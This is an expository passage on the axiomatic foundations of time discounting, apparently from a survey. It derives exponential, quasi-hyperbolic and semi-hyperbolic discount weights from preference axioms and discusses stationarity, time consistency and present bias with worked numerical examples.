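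The question that produced these weights also explains why their ratios are unique. For any two periods s and t that matter to the person, let the outcome be b in all the others. Compare "g in s, b in t" with a mixture of "g in both" and "b in both", and let λ be the share of "g in both" that makes the two equally good. Any weighted sum that represents the preferences must satisfy

w(s) = λ[w(s) + w(t)], and therefore w(s)/w(t) = λ/(1−λ).

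With λ = 0.6, the ratio of the weights is 3 to 2. This ratio is the same in every representation, because λ describes the person's preferences, not how a theorist represents them. A zero weight is also the same in every representation, because it means that no change in that period ever matters to the person. A mixture-linear u that ranks the outcomes correctly is fixed once its values at g and b are chosen, so only its scale and origin are free.

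### Removing one axiom at a time

Each of the five axioms rules out some kind of person whom the other four allow. Examples of these people show what each axiom contributes, again using chances p and q of a good outcome in two periods.

Suppose first that the person cannot always compare streams. They consider one stream at least as good as another only if it offers at least as high a chance in both periods, and otherwise decline to rank the two. This ranking is transitive and satisfies the other four axioms. But we cannot infer the weights, because the person never states how much of a chance in period 1 would make up for a loss in period 2. Any non-negative weights agree with every "at least as good" comparison the person makes.

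Non-triviality excludes much less, only the case where a person finds all outcomes equally good when each fills every period. By monotonicity, such a person would be indifferent between all streams. A constant u would then represent these preferences with any weights, so the uniqueness clause would fail.

#### Without mixture independence

The patient who needs two doses of a medicine, and so ranks streams by pq, satisfies every axiom except mixture independence. A dose in one period is worth more to this patient when a dose in the other is likely, and no weighted sum can represent this preference.

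Mixture independence also restricts attitudes to risk within a single period. For streams that differ in only one period, it amounts to von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition for lotteries. Fishburn discusses a famous problem for that condition, raised by Maurice Allais. People choose between $500,000 for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

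Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first case and the 10% chance in the second. Independence rules out this combination. Let T be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000 and otherwise nothing. In each case, the two options differ only in whether they yield $500,000 or T with probability 0.11. With the remaining probability of 0.89, both options yield $500,000 in the first case and nothing in the second.

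Allais concluded that the condition is unreasonable. Leonard Savage, who defended it, thought many people would want to revise their choices once they saw the inconsistency. If these lotteries are the outcomes of one period and nothing else changes, the same choices violate mixture independence. A person can therefore violate the axiom without caring how one period affects another.

#### Without mixture continuity

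Someone who looks at period 1 first, and at period 2 only to break ties, finds (p, q) at least as good as (p′, q′) if p is greater than p′, or if p equals p′ and q is at least q′. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies non-triviality and monotonicity. It also satisfies mixture independence, because mixing both streams with a third shrinks the difference between p and p′ without reversing it, and leaves equal chances equal.

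Mixture continuity fails for x = (1, 0), y = (0, 1) and z = (0, 0), where y is the certainty of a good outcome in period 2. The mixture xαz is (α, 0). For any positive α, it is better than y because it offers some chance of a good outcome in period 1 and y offers none. At α = 0 it is (0, 0), which is worse than y. The set of proportions at which the mixture is at least as good as y therefore contains every number above 0 up to 1, but not 0 itself, so it is not closed.

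No weighted sum represents this ranking. If w(2) is positive, a certain good outcome in period 2 outweighs a small enough chance of one in period 1. If w(2) is zero, the sum cannot use period 2 to break ties. No other numerical function represents the ranking either. For each p, there would have to be a gap between the values of (p, 0) and (p, 1), and the gaps for different p could not overlap. Each gap would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more possible values of p than fractions.

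Fishburn reports a general result by Melvin Hausner for preferences that need not satisfy continuity. These preferences have a lexicographic representation, which consists of mixture-linear functions arranged in order, possibly infinitely many. Each function matters only if two options tie on all the earlier ones.

Fishburn also tests whether continuity is plausible by asking whether a person would rather have $1 for certain or a gamble that pays $2 unless n coin tosses all land heads, in which case the person is executed. Someone who would take the dollar no matter how large n is violates continuity. With 100 tosses, the chance of execution is less than one in 10^30, and people accept greater risks whenever they cross a street. This makes continuity seem a fairly mild assumption for most choices over time too. The tie-breaking person would refuse to give up a one-in-a-billion chance of something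 good today to get the same thing for certain tomorrow.

#### Without monotonicity

Without monotonicity, the proof still gives U(x) = U_1(x_1) + … + U_n(x_n), but each period may have its own utility function. Suppose period 1 is breakfast and period 2 is dinner. Coffee is worth 1 at breakfast and 0 at dinner, while wine is worth 0 at breakfast and 2 at dinner. Wine at both meals is worth 2 and coffee at both is worth 1, so wine is the better outcome. Monotonicity would then require wine at both meals to be at least as good as coffee followed by wine, but it is worse, because coffee followed by wine is worth 3.

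This person's tastes are ordinary and satisfy the other four axioms, but they have no discount function because there is no common utility function for the weights to multiply. Fishburn shows that the separate functions are unique up to multiplying all of them by the same positive number and adding a separate constant to each. One can therefore compare the gain from switching to coffee at breakfast with the gain from switching to wine at dinner, but one cannot say how much of the difference between these gains comes from the drinks and how much from the weights of the periods.

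When the outcomes are lotteries, monotonicity can fail even if a person ranks sure amounts of money in the same order in every period. Suppose a person's utility for money is √x in period 1 and x in period 2, so they prefer more money to less in both. In period 1 they would rather have a certain $30 than an even chance of $100 (about 5.5 against 5), but in period 2 they would choose the gamble (50 against 30). The gamble counts as the better outcome because having it in both periods is worth 55, while having $30 in both is worth about 35.5. Yet replacing a certain $30 in period 1 with the gamble makes the stream worse, which violates monotonicity.

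The axiom therefore rules out any change in attitude to risk from one period to another, which is why the proof can obtain a single u from a condition on only the order of outcomes. If two mixture-linear functions rank all lotteries in the same order, they can differ only in scale and origin. Agreement on the order of sure amounts alone would not be enough, because the functions could still have quite different shapes.

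### Joint independence follows from mixture independence

Most derivations of discounting from sure streams include a separate axiom, usually joint independence, that keeps the periods from affecting one another. Under joint independence, if two streams differ only in some periods, the preference between them does not depend on the outcomes they share in the other periods. For example, a person who prefers fish to pasta for dinner when lunch is soup must still prefer fish for dinner when lunch is fish.

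Anchugina notes that mixture independence implies this condition and credits the result to Simon Grant and Timothy Van Zandt. A short proof uses four streams. Let r and s be two ways of filling the periods in A, and let c and d be two ways of filling the rest. The stream that combines r with c is written (r, c), and likewise for the others. Suppose (r, c) ≽ (s, c). We need to show that (r, d) ≽ (s, d).

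- Mix both sides of the assumed preference half and half with (s, d). By mixture independence, (r, c)½(s, d) ≽ (s, c)½(s, d).
- The mixture on the left contains r and s in equal parts within A, and c and d in equal parts outside it. So does (s, c)½(r, d), which is therefore the same stream.
- Substituting gives (s, c)½(r, d) ≽ (s, c)½(s, d). Both sides now contain (s, c) in the same proportion, and by mixture independence we can remove it. This leaves (r, d) ≽ (s, d).

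For example, suppose there are three periods and A consists of periods 1 and 2. Let r = (0.9, 0.1) and s = (0.3, 0.6) be the chances of a good outcome in those periods, and let the chance in period 3 be 0 for c and 1 for d. An equal mixture of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.3, 0.6, 1) gives the stream (0.6, 0.35, 0.5), as does an equal mixture of (0.3, 0.6, 0) and (0.9, 0.1, 1).

The proof uses neither continuity nor monotonicity, so joint independence must hold even for the person who looks at period 1 first and the one who wants coffee at breakfast and wine at dinner. This is why the five axioms do not include a separate condition on how periods interact. Anchugina leaves open whether joint independence, given other plausible conditions, implies mixture independence.

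### What remains free

The five axioms do not require the weights to decline or follow any other pattern. With three periods, weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 satisfy the axioms, but so do 1, 0.5 and 0.9, which give the last period more weight than the second. Someone with weights of 1, 2 and 4 would always rather have a good outcome later. With weights of 0, 1 and 0, only period 2 matters, and the weights cannot be scaled so that D(1) = 1, because that requires period 1 to be essential.

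The axioms do not refer to the order of the periods. If one renumbered the periods and rearranged every stream to match, the same axioms would hold, with the weights rearranged. When period 1 is essential, a person facing ten periods can have any nine non-negative numbers as the weights D(2) to D(10), whereas exponential discounting sets all nine with one parameter, δ.

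## Adding stationarity to obtain exponential weights

Exponential weights require a further condition that ties each weight to the one before it. Anchugina's theorem for a finite number of periods uses stationarity for this, together with two smaller conditions.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Essentiality of period 1 | (a, x_2, …, x_n) ≻ (b, x_2, …, x_n) for some a, b and x | Some change in period 1 matters to the person |
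| Impatience | If a ≻ b, then (a, b, x_3, …, x_n) ≻ (b, a, x_3, …, x_n) | The person wants the better of two outcomes first |
| Stationarity | (a, x_2, …, x_n) ≽ (a, y_2, …, y_n) if and only if (x_2, …, x_n, a) ≽ (y_2, …, y_n, a) | If two streams begin with the same outcome, moving it to the end of both leaves the preference unchanged |

Essentiality of period 1 replaces non-triviality, and the other four axioms stay as they were. Preferences satisfy all seven conditions if and only if the person ranks streams by

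U(x) = u(x_1) + δu(x_2) + … + δ^(n−1)u(x_n),

where u is mixture linear and not constant, and δ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The preferences determine δ uniquely, and u up to scale and origin.

Adding an outcome to the front of an infinite stream leaves it infinite, but adding one to an n-period stream gives n + 1 outcomes, and the person's preferences do not cover streams of that length. The finite version of stationarity therefore moves the common first outcome to the end and every other outcome one period earlier. Fishburn's 1970 book already has this form of the axiom.

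### From stationarity to a constant ratio

The five axioms rank streams by the sum of w(t)u(x_t). Take any list of n−1 outcomes, z_1 to z_(n−1), and put a common outcome a in front. Since a adds the same amount to every such stream, the ranking depends only on

w(2)u(z_1) + w(3)u(z_2) + … + w(n)u(z_(n−1)).

With a at the end instead, the ranking depends only on

w(1)u(z_1) + w(2)u(z_2) + … + w(n−1)u(z_(n−1)).

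By stationarity, both sums rank the lists in the same order, so they are additive representations of the same preferences over n−1 periods. Their weights are therefore proportional, by the uniqueness part of the earlier theorem. For some positive δ, w(2) = δw(1), w(3) = δw(2), ..., w(n) = δw(n−1). Dividing every weight by w(1) gives D(t) = δ^(t−1).

The uniqueness result needs at least one positive weight in each sum. Essentiality makes w(1) positive. Under stationarity, a change in period t matters exactly when the same change in period t + 1 matters, so every weight is positive. Non-triviality would have been enough in place of essentiality, because under stationarity either all periods matter or none do.

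So far δ could be any positive number. Weights of 1, 2 and 4 satisfy stationarity with δ = 2, and equal weights satisfy it with δ = 1. Under impatience, whenever a is better than b,

u(a) + δu(b) > u(b) + δu(a), or (1−δ)(u(a) − u(b)) > 0.

Since u(a) is greater than u(b), δ must be below 1. The axiom mentions only the first two periods, so it cannot do much without stationarity. Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.9 satisfy impatience even though the third weight is larger than the second. (With infinitely many periods, the axiom that keeps the sum finite already forces δ below 1.)

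With stationarity, one answer determines the whole discount function. In the earlier example, a person found a 60% chance of $100 in both of two periods as good as a certain $100 in the first, so D(2) = 2/3. If there are four periods and this person gives the same answer about the first two, with nothing in the others, then D(3) = 4/9 and D(4) = 8/27.

### Weights that violate stationarity

Suppose the weights on periods 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.6 and 0.5. They decline, so the person is impatient, but the second weight is 60% of the first while the third is about 83% of the second. The person chooses between utility 1 in period 2 and utility 1.3 in period 3, with zero utility in the other periods. The options could be a 50% and a 65% chance of the same prize. The earlier reward is worth 0.6 and the later one 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65, so the person waits.

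Both streams begin with zero utility in period 1. Moving that common outcome to the end leaves a choice between utility 1 in period 1 and 1.3 in period 2. Their discounted values are 1 and 0.78, so the person now takes the earlier reward, contrary to stationarity. Any later reward between 1.2 and about 1.67 would produce the same reversal. One can build such an example whenever the ratio of successive weights changes from one period to the next, by choosing a later reward large enough to compensate for one delay but not the other.

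Stationarity restricts the weights only when there are at least three periods. With two, it only requires that if x_2 is at least as good as y_2 after a common outcome, it is also at least as good before one. Both comparisons depend only on which outcome has the higher u, so any two positive weights satisfy it. If D(2) = 0.665, for example, this could be an exponential discounter's δ or the product of β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95. A third period requires that D(3)/D(2) equal D(2)/D(1), and each further period adds one more equation. With n periods there are n−2 equations for n−1 weights, leaving one weight free.

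People's choices are unlikely to satisfy these equations exactly, so it matters whether weights that violate them slightly can still have a very different shape. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) addresses this for single dated rewards. It relates the size of the violation to the existence of a nearby exponential discount function, measuring distance by the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights at each date. For example, quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 0.98 violate stationarity slightly, and in every period after period 1 they are 2% below the exponential weights with the same δ.

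### Streams of different lengths

If the person can also compare streams of different lengths, a delay can make a stream longer. *Schedules and Prioritization* (Chen and Urgun, 2026) uses this approach as the first step in a theory of how people divide their time between projects. Chen and Urgun want to derive "bandit" problems from preferences over how a single project might unfold. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses one of several projects to advance while the others stand still. Before they introduce uncertainty about the project's course, they need a discount function for finite streams of lotteries.

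The paper's mixture independence axiom applies only to streams of the same length, which are mixed period by period. Two more axioms connect streams of different lengths, using a blank outcome that stands for nothing happening. Under the first, putting a blank period in front of both streams does not change the preference between them. Under the second, adding a blank period to the end of a stream makes it neither better nor worse.

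Together, these two axioms yield the front-to-end form of stationarity. For streams c and d of equal length, the person prefers "blank, then c" to "blank, then d" exactly when they prefer c to d, and therefore exactly when they prefer "c, then blank" to "d, then blank". Moving the common blank from the front to the end thus preserves the preference. Once the representation is additive, any other common outcome could replace the blank.

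Chen and Urgun do not list monotonicity among their axioms for these streams, and they do not need it. Mixture independence and continuity alone give a sum in which each period may have its own utility function. Stationarity then requires the functions for periods 2 to n to rank streams in the same way as those for periods 1 to n−1, so each function must be δ times the one before, plus a constant. The person who wants coffee at breakfast and wine at dinner has no discount function because their tastes also violate stationarity. They prefer wine to coffee when two streams differ only at dinner, but coffee to wine when the streams differ only at breakfast.

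Their impatience axiom is also weaker than Anchugina's, since it requires only one pair of lotteries for which the person prefers to receive the better one first. One pair is enough because the sign of 1−δ is the same for every pair.

When streams of different lengths are compared, u is unique only up to multiplication by a positive constant. An extra blank period can be worthless only if u(blank) = 0, and adding a constant to u would favour longer or shorter streams. Chen and Urgun state that u is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which is right only for streams of one fixed length.

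### Stationarity, time consistency and time invariance

Stationarity is a condition on the person's initial ranking alone, although people often describe it as sticking to plans. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) quotes a 1964 warning against this reading from Koopmans and two co-authors: "All postulates are concerned with only one ordering". To talk about plans, we need a ranking for each date at which the person might choose.

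Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties of such a series of rankings. In his experiment, students chose between a payment and a slightly different one a week later, and then made similar choices again after four or five weeks. In the four-week version, their choices with $100 as the earlier payment give three amounts:

- A is the amount in one week that the student, choosing today, finds as good as $100 today.
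- B is the amount in five weeks that the student, choosing today, finds as good as $100 in four weeks.
- C is the amount a week later that the student, choosing in four weeks, finds as good as $100 at once.

Preferences are stationary if adding the same delay to two payments doesn't change how the person ranks them at a given date, which makes A equal to B. They are time invariant if the person ranks payments the same way at every date of choice, with delays counted from that date, which makes A equal to C. They are time consistent if the ranking of two payments on fixed dates stays the same as those dates approach, which makes B equal to C. Any two of these equalities imply the third. The table shows four possible sets of answers.

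| A | B | C | Properties the answers are compatible with |
|---|---|---|---|
| $105 | $105 | $105 | All three |
| $108 | $103 | $108 | Time invariance only |
| $108 | $103 | $103 | Time consistency only |
| $108 | $108 | $103 | Stationarity only |

Halevy proves the result for dated payments, and Millner and Heal extend it to infinite streams. Let a be the outcome of the current period, and let x and y be two streams that could follow it.

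- Suppose preferences are stationary and time invariant, and the person plans today to have x rather than y after a. By stationarity, they would also choose x today if both streams began at once. By time invariance, they will choose x next period, when both do begin at once, and so they keep the plan.
- Suppose preferences are time consistent and time invariant, and the person makes the same plan. By time consistency, they will choose x next period. By time invariance, they would also choose x today if both streams began at once, so their preferences are stationary.
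- Suppose preferences are stationary and time consistent, and the person would choose x today if both streams began at once. By stationarity, they also plan to have x after a. By time consistency, they will choose x next period, so their preferences are time invariant.

Each argument also works in reverse, which gives the "if and only if" in the definitions.

A person with present bias therefore has to give up either time invariance or time consistency. Economists usually keep time invariance, which leads to the dynamic inconsistency described earlier. *Continuous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Webb, 2016) shows that, in continuous time, a person who applies the same discount function afresh at every date is time consistent if and only if the function is exponential.

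A group can keep to its plans even if its joint preferences are not stationary. Suppose a couple share everything and have the same utility function, but one discounts exponentially with δ = 0.9 and the other with δ = 0.5. If their joint decisions give both equal weight, their joint discount function is the average of the two, with values 1, 0.7 and 0.53 in the first three periods. The ratios between successive values are 0.7 and about 0.76, so the joint preferences are not stationary, although each partner's are. If the couple can have utility 1 in period 2 or 1.35 in period 3, they plan to wait, because the discounted values are 0.70 and about 0.72.

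When period 2 arrives, equal weights would make the later reward worth 0.7 × 1.35 = 0.945, so the couple would take 1 immediately. Millner and Heal show that such a group is time consistent only if each member's influence changes in proportion to their discount factor. The more patient partner's share must therefore rise from 50% to 0.9/1.4, or about 64%. The later reward is then worth about 1.02, so the couple keep to their plan. But their joint preferences have changed with the date, so they are no longer time invariant.

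These cases weaken the argument that rationality requires stationary preferences because it requires keeping plans. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity, and describes time invariance as a background assumption that only appears harmless. Millner and Heal point out that time-invariant preferences cannot depend on past consumption, which excludes the preferences of a person who wants pasta today because they had fish yesterday. Inconsistent choices also need not come from a failure of stationarity, since about half of Halevy's time-inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences.

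If life is finite, a person with n periods ahead ranks streams of length n now and streams of length n−1 next period, so time invariance needs a new definition. *Axiomatizing Preferences over Varying Time Horizons* (Peitler, 2023) replaces it with constancy. Constancy means that if the last period's outcome is fixed, the person ranks the outcomes before it the same way they will rank streams of length n−1 next period, whatever they have consumed in the meantime. The paper keeps the usual definition of time consistency.

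These two conditions explain the front-to-end form of stationarity. By constancy, the person prefers "x, then a" to "y, then a" today if and only if they will prefer x to y next period. By time consistency, they will prefer x to y next period if and only if they prefer "a, then x" to "a, then y" today.

The converse is false, because someone could satisfy the finite form of stationarity at every age and still discount with δ = 0.95 at thirty and 0.8 at sixty. Peitler notes that adding either constancy or time consistency would rule this out. He also derives exponential discounting from the two conditions together, for a person who maximises expected utility over whole sequences and cares about the order of outcomes. His proof requires no separate axiom for separability across periods, but it requires at least three periods. With two, the value of a sequence can also contain the product of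 the two periods' utilities, as it does for the patient who needs both doses of a medicine.

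## Weakening stationarity to obtain quasi-hyperbolic weights

Quasi-hyperbolic weights violate stationarity only in the step from period 1 to period 2. Anchugina therefore keeps weak order, mixture independence, mixture continuity and monotonicity, which still give an additive representation, and requires stationarity only from some period T onward. Setting T = 2 gives quasi-hyperbolic weights, and a larger T gives semi-hyperbolic ones. In the table, h stands for the outcomes before those shown and r for the outcomes after them.

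| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Essentiality of periods 1 to T | For some a, b and x, replacing b with a in period t of x makes the stream strictly better, for every t from 1 to T | Each of the first T periods matters to the person |
| Impatience for periods T and T + 1 | If a ≻ b, then (h, a, b, r) ≻ (h, b, a, r), where the two outcomes shown fall in periods T and T + 1 | The person wants the better of two outcomes in period T, not one period later |
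| Stationarity from period T | (h, a, y) ≽ (h, a, z) if and only if (h, y, a) ≽ (h, z, a), where h fills periods 1 to T−1 and y and z are lists of outcomes | Moving a common outcome from period T to the end of both streams leaves the preference unchanged |
| Early bias | If a ≻ c, d ≻ b and (h, e, a, b, r) ~ (h, e, c, d, r), then (h, a, b, r, e) ≽ (h, c, d, r, e), where a and c start in period t, for t from 2 to T | If a trade-off between two adjacent periods is exactly balanced, moving it one period earlier cannot favour the more patient option |

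Early bias is the only axiom without a counterpart in the exponential theorem. It concerns two options, one better in the earlier of two adjacent periods and the other better in the later one, so choosing the second takes patience. If a person is indifferent between them and both move one period closer, the axiom allows her to stay indifferent or to prefer the earlier benefit, but rules out preferring the later one. The shift moves the outcome e from before the trade-off to the end of both streams.

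Anchugina states the axiom for every t up to T, but it makes sense only from t = 2 onward, because at t = 1 there is no earlier period to move to. Her proof uses it only for those later periods.

Preferences satisfy these eight conditions if and only if the person ranks streams by a discounted sum with a mixture-linear, non-constant u and the weights

- D(1) = 1,
- D(t) = β_1β_2…β_(t−1)δ^(t−1) for t from 2 to T,
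- D(t) = δ^(t−T)D(T) after period T,

where 0 < δ < 1 and 0 < β_1 ≤ β_2 ≤ … ≤ β_(T−1) ≤ 1. For a given T, the preferences determine δ and every β uniquely, and u up to scale and origin.

### Finding δ and then β

Let T = 2, and let w(1), …, w(n) be the weights in the additive representation. If we hold the outcome in period 1 fixed, the argument from the exponential proof applies to periods 2 to n, so w(3) = δw(2), w(4) = δw(3), and so on. Impatience for periods 2 and 3 implies that δ < 1.

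This leaves the first step. Choose outcomes that exactly balance a trade-off between periods 2 and 3:

w(2)[u(a) − u(c)] = w(3)[u(d) − u(b)].

The utility gained in the earlier period is then δ times the utility gained in the later one. Suitable outcomes always exist, because lotteries supply every intermediate level of utility. Now move the trade-off to periods 1 and 2. By early bias,

w(1)[u(a) − u(c)] ≥ w(2)[u(d) − u(b)].

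Together the two lines give w(2)/w(1) ≤ δ. Let β = w(2)/(δw(1)). β is positive because periods 1 and 2 both matter, and the inequality implies that it is at most 1. Dividing all the weights by w(1) gives D(1) = 1 and D(t) = βδ^(t−1) for t ≥ 2.

Two indifferences are enough to determine δ and β. Suppose a person finds a 38% chance of a prize in period 2 as good as a 40% chance of it in period 3, with nothing in the other periods. Then δ = 38/40 = 0.95. If both options move one period earlier, they become a 38% chance now and a 40% chance in period 2. Early bias allows the person to prefer the 38% chance, and they might find even a 26.6% chance now as good as the 40% chance in period 2. Then D(2) = 26.6/40 = 0.665, and β = 0.665/0.95 = 0.7.

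Essentiality adds little to the other conditions in this proof. Given non-triviality, impatience makes w(2) positive, and stationarity from period 2 then makes w(3) positive. Early bias makes w(1) positive, since the balanced trade-off could not satisfy the second line if w(1) were zero. But without early bias, weights of 0, 1, 0.95 and 0.9025 would satisfy every condition except essentiality.

Monotonicity is now needed to relate the first period's utility function to the later ones. In the exponential case, stationarity alone could relate each period's function to the next, which is why Chen and Urgun could leave monotonicity out. Stationarity from period 2 relates only the functions for periods 2 to n. Someone might want cake today but salad on every later day, and discount exponentially from tomorrow on. No β describes these preferences, because the person values different things today,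 though the choice of cake looks like present bias. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki face the same problem with sure streams. Using one function u for the first period and another function v for the rest can produce present bias by itself, and they need a further axiom to make v a multiple of u.

### Why the theorem needs a fourth period

With three periods, stationarity from period 2 imposes almost no restriction, just as full stationarity imposes almost none with two. So any three weights are quasi-hyperbolic if the weight falls by no larger a proportion from period 2 to period 3 than from period 1 to period 2. The parameters are then δ = D(3)/D(2) and β = D(2)/δ.

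Suppose a person's weights follow the hyperbola 1/t, so that the first three are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The quasi-hyperbolic formula with δ = 2/3 and β = 3/4 gives the same three weights, so both formulas predict the same choices among three-period streams. They differ in period 4, where the hyperbola gives a weight of 0.25 and the quasi-hyperbolic formula gives 0.222.

Hyperbolic weights violate the axiom. Suppose the person with these weights can have utility 1 in period 3 or 1.4 in period 4. The person waits, since 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.35 exceeds 0.333. If the rewards move to periods 2 and 3, they are worth 0.5 and 0.467, so the person takes the earlier one. Neither choice involves period 1, so quasi-hyperbolic present bias cannot explain the reversal.

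With n periods, stationarity from period 2 imposes n−3 equations on the n−1 weights after the first, one fewer than full stationarity imposes. Apart from inequalities, this one equation is the only difference in strength between the two axioms.

### Several periods of declining impatience

For a larger T, it helps to look at the ratios of successive weights. Let r(t) = w(t+1)/w(t), the share of value that survives a delay from period t to the next. Stationarity from period T makes r(T) and all later ratios equal to δ. One then works backwards:

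- Balance a trade-off between periods T and T + 1 and move it to periods T−1 and T. By the argument above, r(T−1) ≤ δ.
- Balance a trade-off between periods T−1 and T and move it one period earlier. This gives r(T−2) ≤ r(T−1).
- Continue until the trade-off reaches periods 1 and 2, which gives r(1) ≤ r(2).

The ratios r(t) therefore never decrease as t increases toward T, and none exceeds δ. Setting β_t = r(t)/δ gives β_1 ≤ β_2 ≤ … ≤ β_(T−1) ≤ 1.

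Here are the weights for T = 3, with β_1 = 0.8, β_2 = 0.9 and δ = 0.95.

| Period | Weight | As a share of the previous weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 0.760 | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 |
| 4 | 0.617 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.95 |

For this person, a 38% chance of a prize in period 3 is as good as a 40% chance in period 4. A 34.2% chance in period 2 is as good as a 40% chance in period 3, and a 30.4% chance now, in period 1, is as good as a 40% chance in period 2. A quasi-hyperbolic formula fitted to the first three weights has δ = 0.855 and β of about 0.89. It gives a fourth weight of 0.556, while these preferences imply 0.617.

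Hayashi suggested weights of this form in 2003 but gave no axioms for them, remarking that the case was somewhat complicated. In Anchugina's framework, deriving them takes only a few more lines than deriving the quasi-hyperbolic weights. She was responding to experiments by Chark and colleagues, who found that impatience declines over the near future and is constant after that. Their evidence suggests that each β is strictly larger than the one before, but Anchugina allows them to be equal, which makes exponential discounting the case T = 1 and quasi-hyperbolic discounting the case T = 2.

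The theorem takes T as given. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter also satisfies the axioms for T = 3, with β_2 = 1, so preferences can reveal only the smallest T that works. A large T makes the model hard to refute. When T = n−1, there are as many parameters as weights to explain, so the model requires only that the weights decline and that the ratio of each weight to the one before never falls. With four periods and T = 3, for example, δ = 0.75, β_1 = 2/3 and β_2 = 8/9 reproduce the hyperbola 1/t exactly.

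### Dropping early bias

If T = 2 and early bias is not assumed, β can be any positive number. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki prove the corresponding result for sure streams, where a condition close to early bias holds exactly when β is at most 1. If early bias required the person to remain indifferent after the move, β would equal 1 and discounting would be exponential.

A β above 1 produces future bias, meaning that a person is more willing to wait when the earlier reward is immediate. With β = 1.04 and δ = 0.95, the second weight is 0.988. A person offered utility 1 now or 1.04 next period waits, because the later reward is worth about 1.03 now. If both rewards are a period further away, the person takes the earlier one, because 0.95 × 1.04 is less than 1. With β = 1.2, the second weight is 1.14, so the person would rather have any good outcome next period than today. The Impatience axiom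 does not rule this out, because it now covers only periods 2 and 3.

If such a person applies the same weights again in each period, they keep revising their plans, but in the opposite direction from someone with present bias. *Temptation* (2024) describes them as ending up with less utility in the present than they had planned. They might plan a holiday for next month, then postpone it when the month comes. In Montiel Olea and Strzalecki's online pilot, at least 30% of the subjects who chose between hypothetical sums of money had β above 1, which indicates future bias.

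For a larger T, dropping early bias lets D(2) to D(T) be any positive numbers. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki use the name "semi-hyperbolic" for a similar class, in which the weights must decline but need not follow any other pattern until a constant ratio sets in. The weights 1, 0.95, 0.6 and 0.57 belong to their class but not to Anchugina's, because the weight falls by 5% at the first step and 37% at the second. Someone indifferent between two options that trade off periods 2 and 3 would therefore prefer the more patient option if both were moved one period earlier.

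With finitely many periods, the wider class contains every declining discount function, since the constant ratio can begin at the end. With infinitely many, Montiel Olea and Strzalecki show that it can approximate any declining discount function with a finite total, provided the outcomes are bounded. This makes the class useful for approximation, but by itself it predicts very little about a short horizon. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki also propose a three-parameter version, whose successive ratios are αβδ, βδ, and then δ forever. The T = 3 weights in the table fit this version with β = 0.9 and α of about 0.89. Early bias here means that neither α nor β exceeds 1.

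One can also weaken stationarity so that the ratios of successive weights never become constant. *Intertemporal choice with different short-term and long-term discount factors* (Blavatskyy, 2015) divides time into blocks of equal length, such as weeks. Stationarity holds for moves of a whole block, and a limited form of it holds within each block. This gives a daily discount factor within the week and a separate factor from one week to the next. If the factors are 0.99 a day and 0.9 a week, the weight falls by 1% with each day within a week, but by about 4.4% from the last day of one week to the first day of the next. The larger drop recurs every week, however distant, so it isn't tied to the present. Blavatskyy has in mind cases such as a borrower who pays no extra interest within a credit period, or an organisation with an annual budget.

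### Present bias without β and δ

Early bias restricts every step up to period T, although the reversals that first led economists to doubt stationarity involve an immediate reward. Chakraborty (2017), in *Present Bias*, looks for the most general preferences that allow these reversals and no reversals in the opposite direction. (*Econometrica* published the final version in 2021.)

Chakraborty replaces stationarity with an axiom called Weak Present Bias, which applies to preferences over single dated rewards. If a person finds $110 in a week at least as good as $100 today, they must also find $110 in five weeks at least as good as $100 in four. Delaying both payments by four weeks removes any advantage the $100 had from being immediate and changes nothing else about the choice. The converse need not hold, so a person may prefer $100 today to $110 in a week but prefer $110 in five weeks to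 $100 in four.

If the person has a single u and a discount function D, the axiom requires any given delay to reduce value by at least as large a share when it starts now as when it starts later. This is weaker than early bias. Weights of 1, 0.7, 0.665 and 0.532 satisfy the axiom because the largest proportional drop comes first, even though the third drop is proportionally larger than the second.

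The axiom doesn't imply that the person has a discount function, however. Together with completeness, transitivity, continuity, impatience and a preference for larger rewards, it is equivalent to ranking each reward x in period t by the smallest value of

u^(−1)(δ^(t−1)u(x))

over a whole set of utility functions u. Each function gives a present equivalent, the immediate amount that someone with that u would find as good as the delayed reward. The person acts as if unsure of their future tastes and adopts the most cautious estimate. For an immediate reward, every function gives x itself, so caution lowers the value of future rewards only.

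Quasi-hyperbolic discounting with u(x) = x is a special case, and Chakraborty constructs the set of functions that produces it. For β = 0.7, δ = 0.95 and a reward of $100 next period, the function that determines the reward's present value rises steeply to 95 at $66.50, then slowly to 100 at $100. Under this function, the reward's discounted utility is 95, the same as the utility of $66.50 now. That amount equals βδ × $100, and no other function in the set gives a lower one. A much smaller set can also produce reversals. In another of Chakraborty's examples, two functions are enough to reverse the choice between $100 and $110, though by less than a cent each way.

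Hyperbolic discounting also satisfies Weak Present Bias, so excluding it requires a further axiom, which Chakraborty calls eventual stationarity. Roughly, if the larger reward comes late enough after the smaller one, the person will prefer the smaller one no matter how far both are moved into the future. Suppose u(x) = x and compare $100 with $200 fourteen periods later. With δ = 0.95, the $200 is worth at most $97.50 at the date of the $100, so a quasi-hyperbolic discounter never waits. With weights of 1/t, the person waits whenever the $100 is due after period 14, and for any longer gap there is also a date after which they wait.

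Chakraborty's representation can also allow for choices that are hard to reconcile with any theorem based on mixture independence. In an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma, 82% of subjects chose 100 guilders now over 110 guilders in four weeks, but only 37% chose the smaller sum when both payments were delayed by another 26 weeks. When each payment had only a 50% chance of arriving, these shares fell to 39% and 33%, so most of the present bias disappeared.

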